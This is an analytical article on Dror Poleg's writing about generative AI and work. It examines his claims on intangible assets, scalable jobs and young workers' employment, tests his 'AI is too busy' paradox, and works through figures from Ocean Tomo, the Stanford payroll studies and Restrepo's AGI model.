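# Dror Poleg on generative AI, work and careers

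## Who Dror Poleg is and why he thinks effort no longer predicts reward

Dror Poleg is an economic historian, author and speaker who writes about how technology changes work, cities and markets. Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, he has written increasingly about generative AI, which is software that produces text, code, images or other content from instructions. He sees AI as part of a longer change in the economy, in which a person's effort has become a poor predictor of their reward.

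Poleg came to AI through real estate. He worked as an executive in technology and private equity and holds a master's degree in economic history from the London School of Economics. When Bert Broadhead interviewed him for the podcast *Building Our Future*, Poleg co-chaired a technology council of the Urban Land Institute, a property-industry body, and advised landlords such as British Land. According to the bookseller AbeBooks, his first book, *Rethinking Real Estate* (2019), examined how technology reshapes workplaces. He turned to AI gradually. The *Research* page of his website lists some of his past predictions, including a July 2020 post about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and a line from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release: "The biggest threat to your job is not a robot; it's your colleague." Poleg chose which predictions to list, so the list can't show how accurate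 he is, but it does show that he had this idea before ChatGPT came out. Through 2023 he wrote about both empty offices and AI.

Poleg also sells keynote talks and private hour-long briefings on AI and work. His next book, *All Swans Are Black*, comes out on 11 March 2027. The title plays on "black swan", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for a rare, unforeseen event with large consequences. According to Pan Macmillan's page for the book, Poleg argues that such events have become the norm, that the move from factories to software and stories has "fractured the relationship between effort and reward", and that four rules can help people live with the result.

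Poleg has made most of the argument so far in short newsletter essays. *Stop The Music*, published at the end of December 2022, expanded a Twitter thread about cinema musicians who lost their jobs to recorded soundtracks. The later dates come from the *Archive* on Poleg's website. "Is Your Job Safe?" and "How scalable is your job?" followed in March and May 2023. "The Nonlinear Economy" set out the general theory on 19 March 2025, and "AI Is Too Busy To Take Your Job" followed on 12 May and "You Don't Need AI" in September. He reworked the musicians thread as "Who Will Get Canned in 2026?" on 30 December 2025, and published "Welcome To The Jobless Boom", about output growing while employment barely changes, on 18 February 2026. *Deep Dives* (Poleg, 2026) added charts on hiring and growth in August 2026.

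### Soap bars and hit songs

In mathematics, a relationship is linear when output changes in fixed proportion to input. If one worker packs 100 boxes an hour, ten workers pack 1,000. In *The Nonlinear Economy*, Poleg uses the word more loosely, calling production nonlinear when it is "unpredictable, disproportionate, and volatile". Disproportionate growth can be predictable, as when savings earn compound interest and anyone can work out the balance twenty years ahead. An unpredictable result can also be proportionate, since doubling the stake on a coin toss doubles the prize. Poleg's thesis depends on both disproportion and unpredictability, because he argues that the same work may earn nothing or a fortune and that nobody can tell beforehand which.

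Poleg starts with a change in what companies own. He says that fifty years ago most businesses dealt in physical things such as car parts and raw materials, while most of their assets today are intangible, such as software, brands, content and know-how. Technology and finance companies account for part of this shift, but he puts more weight on how physical goods have changed, since the value of a Tesla car, a Marriott hotel or a swarm of military drones now depends on software and stories.

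Next he argues that people produce intangibles differently from physical goods. A soap maker follows a recipe and knows how many more bars another shift will yield. A songwriter can spend the same hours on two songs, only for nobody to play one and millions to play the other, and copying the hit's recipe does not reproduce the hit. The results are so disproportionate because serving one more listener costs almost nothing once a song exists, whereas the soap maker must buy more fat and lye for every extra bar. Poleg extends the contrast from making things to marketing them, and concludes that extreme uncertainty, once confined to "a few tiny industries like show business and semiconductors", now governs all business.

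Soap is an odd example of the older world, because stories were helping to sell it decades before Poleg's turning point. Procter & Gamble sponsored radio serials to advertise it in the 1930s, which is how the soap opera got its name. Factories did not guarantee a predictable return either. Ford launched the Edsel in 1957 after years of planning and dropped it about two years later, even though it was an ordinary car made of known parts in known quantities. Poleg grants that the twentieth century had surprises and claims only that "the range of outcomes was contained". But he does not measure that range for either period, so the reader cannot check how much it has changed.

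He then argues that cities, companies and management methods grew up around predictable production and no longer fit. His best example comes from a later essay, *Welcome To The Jobless Boom*, which describes a forecasting model from NAIOP, a commercial property association, that had tracked demand for offices for decades and then missed by 90%. The model assumed that a growing economy hires more people, who need more desks. The miss shows that this old rule failed, but it is weaker evidence for the cause Poleg has in mind, because the pandemic had meanwhile sent office workers home, and that alone would have thrown the forecast off.

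Poleg thinks a theory of the economy can be useful even when outcomes are this uncertain, and he uses roulette to explain why. Nobody can predict the next number, but a player who understands the game can decide how much to risk, pool bets with others, choose a better table or walk away. For example, choosing a European wheel over an American one roughly halves the expected loss. A bet on a single number pays 35 to 1 on both, but the European wheel has 37 pockets and the American wheel has an extra zero, making 38. The player therefore loses on average 1/37 of the stake (about 2.7%) on the European wheel and 2/38 (about 5.3%) on the American one.

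The comparison with roulette makes careers and companies look better than they are, though. Roulette's odds are fixed and known, while a songwriter or start-up founder can only guess at the odds and at how large a bet is sensible. Every roulette bet also loses money on average, so the best move is not to play, but most people who need an income don't have that choice. Poleg partly concedes this when he advises avoiding the game "if you can".

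### Where the 90% comes from

The only statistic in "The Nonlinear Economy" is Poleg's claim that 90% of the assets on the balance sheets of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, were tangible fifty years ago and around 90% are intangible today. He names no source, but the figures closely match a series from Ocean Tomo, an American intellectual property firm. That series begins in 1975, fifty years before he wrote.

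Ocean Tomo takes the companies' market capitalization (the price of all their shares), subtracts the value of their net tangible assets, and calls the remainder intangible. If M is market capitalization and T is net tangible assets, the intangible share is (M − T)/M. The table's 1995 value comes from a popular chart, Voronoi's *The Soaring Value of Intangible Assets in the S&P 500* (2024). The right-hand column is M/T, calculated from the intangible shares.

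| Year | Intangible share of market value | Market value per dollar of net tangible assets |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 17% | $1.20 |
| 1985 | 32% | $1.47 |
| 1995 | 68% | $3.13 |
| 2005 | 79% | $4.76 |
| 2015 | 84% | $6.25 |
| 2020 | about 90% | about $10 |
| 2025 | about 92% | about $12.50 |

So Poleg's figure for the past is somewhat high, since the tangible share in 1975 was 83%. His larger mistake is to treat the series as a share of the balance sheet. Accountants leave many intangible assets out of financial statements, and the Conference Board's *Making Intangibles Tangible* discusses the case for reporting them separately. A brand that a company built itself generally does not appear among its assets, while a brand that it bought along with another company does. Voronoi makes the same common mistake by presenting the series as a share of "total assets", whereas Elsten and Hill (2017)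 correctly treat it as a share of market capitalization.

The mistake matters because anything that moves share prices also changes the remainder. A company with $10 billion of net tangible assets and a market value of $50 billion has an intangible share of 80%. If investors grow excited and the share price doubles, the intangible share rises to 90%, though the company has written no new code and won no new customers. Ocean Tomo (2015) called the quantity "implied intangible asset value", which is the more careful name. Its chief executive thought then that the valuation of intangibles might be at its peak, but the intangible share has since risen by another eight percentage points.

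Poleg himself has given a reason to distrust share prices as a measure. He writes in the subtitle of his July 2025 essay "Are We in a Bubble?", listed in *Dror Poleg's Newsletter Archive*, that "the only way to identify a bubble is to see it pop". If that is right, some unknown part of the 92% could be a bubble, and Ocean Tomo's subtraction would still count it as an asset.

None of this refutes the premise, which has better support elsewhere. Farago (2018), reviewing Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake's *Capitalism without Capital*, reports that investment in intangible assets already exceeded investment in tangible ones in the United States and the United Kingdom. Investment is money that companies spend, so rising share prices don't inflate it. The finding shows only that intangibles make up more than half of investment, which is far from 90%, but that is enough to support the direction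 of Poleg's argument.

The book also provides a mechanism, where Poleg relies on an analogy with songs. Haskel and Westlake describe four properties of intangibles. They are scalable, since a company can use the same software in one shop or a thousand. Their costs are sunk, because a failed app leaves almost nothing to sell, while a failed factory leaves land and machines. They spill over, as when a rival copies a design. And they have synergies, so an idea may be worth little until someone combines it with another. Scalability increases the possible gains and sunk costs increase the possible losses, while spillovers and synergies make it hard to say who will gain. Farago reports the conclusion that the value of intangible investments is more uncertain, which is close to what Poleg says about companies.

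### From companies to paychecks

Poleg's thesis is also about workers, however, and employment contracts partly protect their pay from swings in a company's fortunes. A hypothetical studio makes 100 films a year at $10 million each. Every film has a one-in-ten chance of earning $150 million and otherwise earns nothing. Any one film will probably lose its whole budget. Across 100 independent films, though, the studio can expect about ten hits, and in most years it will have between four and sixteen. With only four hits it would lose $400 million, but the owners would bear that loss. The camera operator earns the same weekly wage on the flops as on the hits, unless the studio cuts staff or goes bankrupt.

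A high intangible share is therefore compatible with steady pay. The share also covers only large listed companies, and many people work for hospitals, schools, governments and small firms outside the index.

Pay in shares and self-employment can also expose workers to this uncertainty. UCLA Anderson Review, summarizing research by Crouzet, Eberly, Eisfeldt and Papanikolaou, reports that companies with substantial intangible assets get more of their financing from their own employees and founders. An employee who accepts stock in place of some salary takes on part of the studio's risk. Someone who sells courses or videos directly to an online audience has no employer to average the hits with the flops. Poleg was writing about such people before ChatGPT. In *Winner Takes Most*, an essay from the period of enthusiasm for NFTs (tradable digital certificates of ownership), Poleg observed that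 the internet exposes ordinary workers to anxieties once reserved for pop stars.

To show that effort predicts reward less well than it used to, one would need data on how much incomes differ among people with the same training and hours, whether that gap has grown, and how much each person's income varies from year to year. Pay gaps and yearly variation need not change together. For example, surgeons' pay could pull far ahead of nurses' while every surgeon and nurse had a steady income. "The Nonlinear Economy" has no figures of either kind, so its claim about personal reward is, for now, a plausible extension of a claim about companies.

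### What AI adds

By Ocean Tomo's numbers, 62 of the 75 percentage points in the shift toward intangibles had come by 2005, and nearly all of them by 2020. Generative AI cannot have caused a change that was almost complete two years before ChatGPT, and Poleg does not say it did. In "Stop The Music" he stressed that technology had long been disrupting creative work, citing records, talking films and fitness instructors on video.

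Poleg thinks AI is speeding up this change and taking it further. In his August 2022 prediction, the danger was a colleague with better tools who could serve many more customers. By the end of 2025, in *Who Will Get Canned in 2026?*, he thought this had become "a secondary concern" because AI "increasingly does the work itself", from customer service to first drafts of code. Companies can store and copy a skill that once required a person's presence, much as the recording industry did with music, so the skill becomes another intangible asset. In the same essay, he calls this process just one piece of the nonlinear economy.

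AI may not make every part of such work more of a gamble. A shop owner who needs a passable logo can now get one in minutes at a known price, which makes the purchase fairly predictable. Selling plausibly becomes more uncertain. If anyone can produce a decent song, app or advertisement, many more of them compete for the same attention, and the quality of each is a weaker predictor of how it will do.

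Poleg's use of "inputs" and "outputs" also shifts between essays. In "The Nonlinear Economy" the input is effort and the output is whatever success follows. In "Welcome To The Jobless Boom" the inputs are land and employees, and the outputs are revenue and profits. A company can double its sales without hiring anyone while its existing staff still earn predictable salaries for predictable work. The people it did not hire are worse off because of a shortage of openings, which can arise even where effort on the job is still rewarded as before.

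## Which jobs AI exposes, and who gains within them

Economists use "exposure" to mean how much of an occupation's work AI can perform or speed up. Exposure alone does not mean job loss, because a faster worker may get more done. But that worker can still lose out to a colleague with better tools or a cheap "canned" copy of the skill, the two threats Poleg describes.

### Colleagues and canned music

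In *The Scalable Imagination*, Poleg explains the threat from colleagues with an 1890 remark by the economist Alfred Marshall, who wrote that singers' top earnings were unlikely to rise much while a human voice could reach only a limited number of people. Marshall had identified the right limit, though Poleg treats the remark as a failure of imagination. Once records and radio removed that limit, the most popular singers could take audiences from local singers everywhere. Poleg thinks doctors are now in a similar position, because a doctor who works by video can see a few more patients a day and look worldwide for those who will pay the most.

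His main example of a canned skill is cinema music. Silent films needed live accompaniment, and by Poleg's figures about 24,000 musicians worked in North American cinemas in 1927, when the first feature film with synchronized singing and speech came out. By 1930 about 7,200 of them (30%) had lost their jobs. Their union spent the equivalent of $10 million on a campaign against "canned music", and its president predicted that the public would not always accept it. Recordings never matched live players, but most of the audience did not mind, and cinema owners no longer had to pay a band. The Depression, which began in late 1929, probably explains some of the early losses, but cinemas did not rehire the musicians when it ended.

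Cinema music is also an example of the threat from colleagues. One union advertisement complained that 300 musicians in Hollywood supplied the music for thousands of theatres. If that was right, each Hollywood player did the work of about 80 local ones, but somebody in the profession still earned money from every soundtrack. Similarly, when an online teacher wins a local teacher's pupils, the money still goes to a teacher. With generative AI, the money may go to nobody in the profession. When a shop has a chatbot answer its customers, the gains go to the shop, the customers and the company that sells the chatbot, and possibly to no customer-service worker. Poleg's later emphasis on canned skills therefore changes who wins as well as who loses. He expects human work in such fields to survive as live music has, as "a premium experience for those who want it".

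### Eight levers and a teacher

In *How scalable is your job?*, Poleg lists eight "levers" that determine how far a person can scale their work.

| Lever | Question | Poleg's example |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Can you do the work remotely? | Singers, whose voices once reached only one room |
| Concurrence | How many paying customers can you serve at once? | A masseuse serves one, a news anchor potentially billions |
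| Sociality | Do people pay you because others do? | Students join a class because their friends are in it |
| Savings | How much cheaper is remote delivery? | Work that no longer needs an office |
| Productization | How much of the work can you package and sell? | A teacher's recorded lessons, a doctor's book |
| Leverage | How much more can you produce with the same input? | A doctor sees 12 patients a day by video instead of 7 |
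| Non-linearity | How loosely does reward follow effort? | Driving a truck is linear, posting on TikTok is not |
| Matching | How much more would the ideal customer pay? | 30% for a bilingual babysitter, perhaps 10,000% for the top expert on a rare disease |

The list does not measure exposure to AI. Poleg discusses AI under only two of the levers, productization and leverage, and the other six would have made sense before ChatGPT. A high score also doesn't show whether a worker will gain or lose. A teacher who can work remotely can recruit pupils in another city, but teachers in that city can recruit her pupils too.

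Poleg argues that small advantages multiply, and he illustrates this with a remote teacher. She teaches one extra class a day, takes 30% more students per class, spends 25% less time producing new material and finds students who will pay 40% more. He concludes that such modest improvements "can result in a 5X or 100X increase in one's income". He does not say how many classes she taught before. If it was five a day, her income grows by a factor of

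6/5 × 1.3 × 1.4 × 1/0.75 ≈ 2.9

Even 2.9 is a high estimate, because the last term assumes that she spends all her working time on new material and can sell every hour she saves. If preparation takes a fifth of her week, cutting it by a quarter frees only 5% of her time, and the total falls to about 2.3. She may also use the saved time to teach the extra class, in which case the calculation counts one gain twice.

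Poleg's figures require a much bigger change. Suppose she started with 30 students per class, so that a 30% increase gives her 39. With the other gains unchanged, she would need about 67 students in every class to earn five times as much, and about 1,340 to earn 100 times as much. Recorded lessons could reach that many people, but selling recordings is a different business from teaching slightly larger classes. High fixed costs could also help explain a fivefold increase. If they took up half of her original revenue, multiplying revenue by 2.9 would multiply her profit by nearly five, but a remote teacher is unlikely to have such costs.

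Even the smaller increase is enough to threaten her colleagues' jobs. With 20% more classes and 30% more students in each, she teaches 56% more students. If every teacher did the same and the number of students stayed fixed, about 64 teachers could do the work of 100.

### Programmers and superstars

Poleg applied this reasoning to programmers in *Is Your Job Safe?* (2023). At the time, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that software developer jobs would grow by more than 25% over a decade, compared with 5% for all jobs. Poleg had just asked ChatGPT for a small app and received working code within seconds. He inferred that ideas, more than coding skill, would now limit what people could build. More people could therefore compete, and the rewards would grow because software could take over more of the economy. He expected most newcomers to earn nothing, a few to become very rich,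 and developers with stable jobs to make up a smaller share of the total. He cited Instagram as a precedent because it let amateurs compete with professional photographers.

The share of software makers with steady jobs can fall even as the number of those jobs grows. Suppose 90 of 100 people who make software have steady jobs. If 200 hobbyists and founders join them and employers hire another 30 people, the number of steady jobs grows by a third, but their share falls from 90% to 36%. Rising developer employment would therefore not refute Poleg. His claim that programmers will have "no floor underneath" them is easier to test, because it implies that ordinary developers will have more trouble finding work or see their pay fall.

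The economist Sherwin Rosen had worked out the theory behind the large prizes in 1981. Rosen argued that technology which lets one person serve a bigger market concentrates income among the most talented, provided that customers don't regard a lesser talent as an equally good substitute. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, uses a version of the model in which the best performers work in the largest theatres. A theatre's revenue is

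Y = π(st)^(1/γ)

where s is the theatre's size, t is the performer's talent, π is the price of the output and γ reflects how costly it is to operate on a large scale. Suppose one theatre is 10% larger than another and its performer is 10% more talented. When γ is 1, it earns 21% more. If new technology makes large audiences cheaper to serve and γ falls to 0.5, the same difference in size and talent brings in 46% more.

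Koenig tested the theory using the arrival of television in the US. Early stations mostly filmed live and near their antennas, so a new station gave local entertainers a much larger audience. A government plan largely determined which places got stations first. Where a station opened, the share of entertainers with wages in the top 1% nationally doubled. The share in mid-paid jobs fell, and the total number of employed entertainers fell by about 13%. Koenig found no such changes in places where regulators had unexpectedly frozen station permits, and the local effect disappeared once videotape let stations show programmes from elsewhere. This is good evidence that the larger audiences caused both the stars' gains and the other entertainers' losses.

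Television supports Poleg's account of colleagues, but he expects AI to bring more people into software, and television did not bring more people into performing. It gave performers a bigger audience without making it easier to perform. AI coding tools lower the barrier to entry, so more people may well try programming, even if no more make a living from it. The superstar model also fits only some programming. A consumer app can win customers from every rival at once, but a programmer who looks after one hospital's billing system has a single customer. A slightly better programmer elsewhere can't serve a thousand hospitals in the same way, at least without turning the work into a product.

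### When AI helps beginners

Both of Poleg's threats should widen the gap between the best workers and the rest, but an AI assistant narrowed it in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents at one firm. The assistant suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. The firm introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. On average it raised the rate at which agents resolved problems by 14%, the result that Kharazian, Simon and Stevens cite in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). Novices and less skilled agents improved by about 34%, while the most experienced gained little.

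The assistant narrowed the gap in performance, but that doesn't mean it will narrow the gap in pay by raising wages at the bottom. If a beginner with AI can do nearly what a veteran does, an employer has less reason to pay extra for experience. The experiment also covered agents at only one firm, so it cannot show whether the firm's competitors hired fewer people.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, David Autor and Neil Thompson examine how automation affects pay by dividing the tasks in a job into expert ones, which take specialized knowledge, and inexpert ones, which most workers could do. Accounting software took over inexpert tasks such as filing and basic arithmetic and left the harder reconciliations to people. Fewer people qualified for the remaining work, and over about four decades accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Among inventory clerks, scanners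 and stock systems automated the expert tasks of tracking and pricing, leaving mostly counting and stocking. Far more people could do the job, so employment grew by 175% and wages fell by 13%.

Online shopping surely created some of those inventory jobs too, so two occupations cannot prove the theory. Autor and Thompson have broader evidence from 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by how specialized the vocabulary in task descriptions was, and found that when an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. Their data end before ChatGPT, though. Older software automated tasks that programmers could write down as explicit rules, whereas generative AI can also do many tasks that nobody can reduce to such rules.

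On this theory, the AI assistant in customer support looks more like the inventory clerk's scanner, since it supplies knowledge that agents used to gain through experience. Programming is harder to classify. Autor and Thompson point out that basic coding may be inexpert work for a senior engineer and expert work for a junior one, so the same tool could make the senior's remaining work more valuable while replacing the skill the junior is paid for. Employers do seem to be asking more of beginners. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The most reassuring argument about AI and jobs*, the consultancy PwC found that entry-level roles in highly exposed occupations had become seven times as likely to require skills that used to come later in a career.

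### The dispute over young workers

The best-known evidence that AI hurts beginners comes from Stanford researchers who use records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In November 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. The August 2026 revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports a 19% gap without that adjustment. On this simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four percentage points in about a year.

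The researchers rank occupations by exposure and split them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Employers did not dismiss more of them, and rates of leaving fell in exposed occupations too. Poleg's question "Is your job safe?" is therefore less pressing for young people who have a job than for those looking for one.

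The researchers also separated occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly assists, using records of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Young workers' employment fell where AI did the task, with no such decline where it assisted. This pattern matches Poleg's distinction between a canned skill and a tool that gives its user more leverage, and it is the strongest reason to suspect that AI in particular caused the decline.

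But the payroll data cannot establish the cause. The researchers know which occupations AI could affect but not which employers use it, so anything else that hurt young people in those occupations would look the same. When they account for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 percentage points to 9. This correction may go too far, since AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what universities teach. The ADP sample also may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024 it showed a gap of about 13 points, while a large government survey showed one of about 2, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources do agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points.

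Harvard economist David Deming suspects that remote work, rather than AI, is the cause. He told Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and argued that employers find it harder to train beginners who work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that most of the gap remains when they account for remote work, though other researchers using online profiles and job postings find that it shrinks considerably. If Deming is right, Poleg would still be partly right, because in 2023 he named both remote work and AI as threats to programmers. But he described a different mechanism, in which remote work opens jobs to more competitors and splits them into tasks that AI can do.

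Kharazian, Simon and Stevens studied employment at 21,559 American firms by linking payments recorded by Ramp, a corporate-card company, to workforce records that Revelio Labs builds from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and compared adopters with similar firms that adopted later. Among the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee, entry-level headcount rose by 12% on average over the two years after adoption. The other adopters showed no significant change. Chicago economist Anders Humlum takes this as evidence against AI replacing entry-level workers, since the heaviest users ought to be the first to stop hiring them.

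Unlike the Stanford researchers, Kharazian and colleagues can see which firms pay for AI. But firms choose when to adopt it, so a start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire staff in the same month without either causing the other. Comparing early adopters with later ones reduces this problem, but the heavy spenders' entry-level hiring already differed from the comparison group's in two of the eleven months checked before adoption. The gains in total headcount were statistically significant only in the Information sector, which includes software and media companies.

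The 1,664 heavy spenders were small, with an average of about 27 employees, 10 of them entry-level. A 12% increase in entry-level jobs across all of them would add roughly 2,000 jobs. The 3,969 lighter spenders employed about 400,000 entry-level workers in total, and the entry-level share of their staff fell by half a percentage point. "Entry-level" here refers to seniority, so it includes a 45-year-old in a junior post and excludes a 25-year-old manager.

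So the two results can both be true. Small firms that use AI heavily may be hiring beginners while larger employers cut back. The small firms may even be growing by taking customers from rivals that then hire less, which would be Poleg's threat from colleagues, but between companies. In that case, the Ramp comparison would leave out the harm to those rivals, and it would overstate the benefit to adopters if some of the rivals were in the comparison group.

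Software developers show the same split. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a substantial decline in employment for early-career developers. Kharazian and colleagues find that the firms spending the most on AI have 7% more engineers, and 6% more entry-level engineers, than would be expected without adoption. In the ADP data, base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older ones after ChatGPT's release, although the difference has since narrowed. Part of that rise may not reflect actual raises, because average pay goes up when firms stop hiring their lowest-paid engineers.

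The evidence on people trying to enter programming thus gives some support to Poleg's warning that it would become a less secure career. His prediction of larger rewards with a lower chance of winning them remains untested. Base pay excludes the bonuses and shares through which an employed developer would receive a windfall, and neither dataset tracks the earnings of people who build an app at home and hope it sells.

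## Whether AI will leave enough work for people

Poleg has given three answers to this question since 2023: that most people will no longer need to work, that AI will be too busy to take their jobs, and that the economy already grows without hiring them.

### Three answers in three years

Poleg first addressed the question in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. In *God, AI, and the Scalable Class*, he argued that if AI lets a few experts serve everyone, "most people will not have to work at all". They would still matter as consumers, because companies can't predict which shoes people will like and have to watch what sells. They would also matter as experimenters who stumble on new occupations, as earlier generations did with dog walking and sleep training. Some people might neither produce nor consume much. Poleg compares them to Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, many of whom study scripture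 instead of working. He says he doesn't know whether an economy could support a large group like that.

But companies follow consumers' tastes only if those consumers have money to spend, and most people get their money by working. Consumers without work would need someone to support them, as working Israelis help support the scholars. By Poleg's own account, Israel's secular majority has been trying to end that arrangement.

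By September 2023 Poleg expected people to keep working, but at duller jobs. *The Irony of Automation* starts from the scarcity of computing power, energy and space. Under the principle of comparative advantage, work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if someone else does it better. Poleg reasoned that if software becomes better than people at inventing things, it should be used for inventing, leaving people the "low-value work that software is too busy (or expensive) to worry about". He took a more cheerful view of the idea in *AI Is Too Busy To Take Your Job* in May 2025. Superhuman AI would be busy with missile defence and vaccine development, and people would even take back tasks that software does now. He called this Poleg's Paradox: "the more powerful AI becomes, the more work it leaves" for people.

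"Welcome To The Jobless Boom" (February 2026) gives the third answer, that output and employment have already diverged. Poleg thinks they are "not going to reconverge", at least not through the old mechanisms.

These answers are most consistent when read as successive stages. Poleg wrote the 2025 essay with help from two chatbots, and he admits in a postscript that AI still helping with newsletters is "not yet too busy to take anyone's job". So the paradox is a prediction about a later period, and in "The Irony of Automation" he was thinking of the next few decades. Companies would first replace people with cheap AI, then rehire them once more valuable uses had made AI expensive. In an interview that keenon summarized in *AI Is Too Busy to Take Your Job*, Poleg also connects the energy argument to experimentation and predicts that people will increasingly earn a living by giving one another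 attention and specialized services.

But Poleg doesn't lay out these stages himself, and they fit poorly with his claim that the break between growth and hiring is permanent. If people will one day take tasks back from AI, employment should recover. The stages also require AI to be cheap enough now to replace workers and expensive enough later to make them worth hiring again.

### The paradox in dollars

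Poleg's argument rests on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. Suppose that a unit of compute (processing capacity and the energy behind it) earns a company $50 in its best use, and that AI needs 0.2 units to write a report. Having AI write the report then costs the company $10, because it gives up that much elsewhere. If a person needs an hour to write an equally good report, the company will hire the person only for less than $10 an hour. In general, the highest wage it will pay is

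w = p × q / h

where p is the value of a unit of compute, q is the number of units the task needs and h is the number of hours a person needs. The table shows how the ceiling changes, again with invented numbers.

| Value of a unit of compute | Units AI needs per report | Most a company would pay for an hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.2 | $10 |
| $50 | 0.02 | $1 |
| $500 | 0.2 | $100 |
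| $500 | 0.02 | $10 |

Poleg considers only the rise in p. Better AI can make compute more valuable by creating new uses for it, but it can also reduce the compute needed for an old task. In the last row, compute is ten times as valuable, AI needs a tenth as much of it, and the ceiling is back at $10. So more powerful AI leaves people better-paid work only if the value of compute rises faster than the compute per task falls. Even then, the work may not pay well. A company might be willing to hire someone for $1 an hour, but that doesn't help a person who can't live on it, and a minimum wage would rule the job out.

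Poleg anticipates the objection that older, weaker models could handle trivial tasks cheaply. He replies that they would still use energy that could be decisive in finance or warfare, so "there will always be something better to do" with it. This is a good reason to price the energy at its full value, but the cost of a task can still be tiny. If sorting an email takes a ten-thousandth of a unit of energy, it costs half a cent when a unit is worth $50 and five cents when it is worth $500.

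The reply also assumes that important uses will always need more compute. A hospital may value its first units of compute at thousands of dollars each but have little use for the thousandth, and the value of the next unit is what matters for the report. Poleg's best answer is rivalry, since an army or a trading firm needs more compute than its opponent, however much both have. But even a trading firm won't spend more on compute than it expects to gain from it.

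### Work after AGI

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out this kind of argument mathematically. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading his paper as a formal version of the idea that AI will trade with people because its time is valuable. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, makes two main assumptions. The first is that developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. The second is that compute is limited at any moment but grows without bound. (Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

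The amount of a task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labor, Q is the compute that goes into the task, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. A therapist's empathy might be very expensive to match, which would mean a high α, but Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for any shortcoming.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows. He suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples of supplementary work.

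Restrepo shows that AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside AI. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human. This contradicts Poleg's use of comparative advantage. Suppose AI designs all the houses and people build them. As compute grows, designs pile up while the number of builders stays the same, until the next unit of compute is worth more in building than in design. Once there is enough compute to do both, comparative advantage no longer leaves building to people alone.

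Human work still has value in this economy because it saves compute. Restrepo finds that in the long run a worker who competes with AI earns

W = A × CEU

where A is the value of another unit of compute and CEU is the compute needed to replicate the most demanding task the worker can do. This is the same calculation as $50 × 0.2. People whose work AI leaves alone earn less than the corresponding amount, since otherwise it would pay to automate them too.

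As AI systems add compute, labor's share of income shrinks even if nobody takes a pay cut. If all workers together are worth 100 units of compute, at $1 a unit, they earn $100 in total. That is half of all income when AI systems also have 100 units, 10% when AI has 900 units, and 1% when it has 9,900.

Restrepo also shows that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. He imagines sending a representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce as much as they did before AGI. A competitive economy arranges work to maximize output, so these workers must add at least that much where they are, and their wages equal what they add.

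That guarantee covers workers as a group, so particular workers can still lose. It is also a comparison between the AGI economy and one with no compute at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, find it unclear whether workers would gain by moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the problem, but Poleg predicts an energy shortage. If data centres outbid households for electricity, workers could be poorer even if they earned more dollars.

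Poleg and Restrepo also disagree about which way tasks move between people and AI. When compute is the main constraint, Restrepo finds that its value falls as more of it becomes available, and AI takes over tasks one after another, starting with those that need the least compute. Poleg's argument requires compute to become so valuable that tasks return to people. Restrepo finds that compute can jump in value when better algorithms are the constraint and AI suddenly becomes able to do a new kind of work. This case is the closest to Poleg's mechanism, but in it Restrepo assumes that automated tasks stay automated.

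Poleg concludes that human labor becomes "essential again", but Restrepo thinks that if half of all people stopped working in an AGI economy, "we would not be missed". Other economic models leave people a larger role. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth will depend on people checking what AI produces, because unchecked AI work can look useful while damaging the economy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's equations to physical work, which tends to be harder for machines than for people. If compute stays limited, people can keep such work because automating it costs too much. If compute grows without limit, they keep it only if some essential physical task cannot be automated at any price. Poleg made a similar point about maintaining infrastructure in 2023, and the need for that work may protect more jobs than the busy AI he describes.

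### How scarce is compute?

AI may have to become very expensive for the paradox to hold in skilled work. For example, if AI could do a physics calculation for $3, an expert who needed eight hours for it could earn at most about 38 cents an hour.

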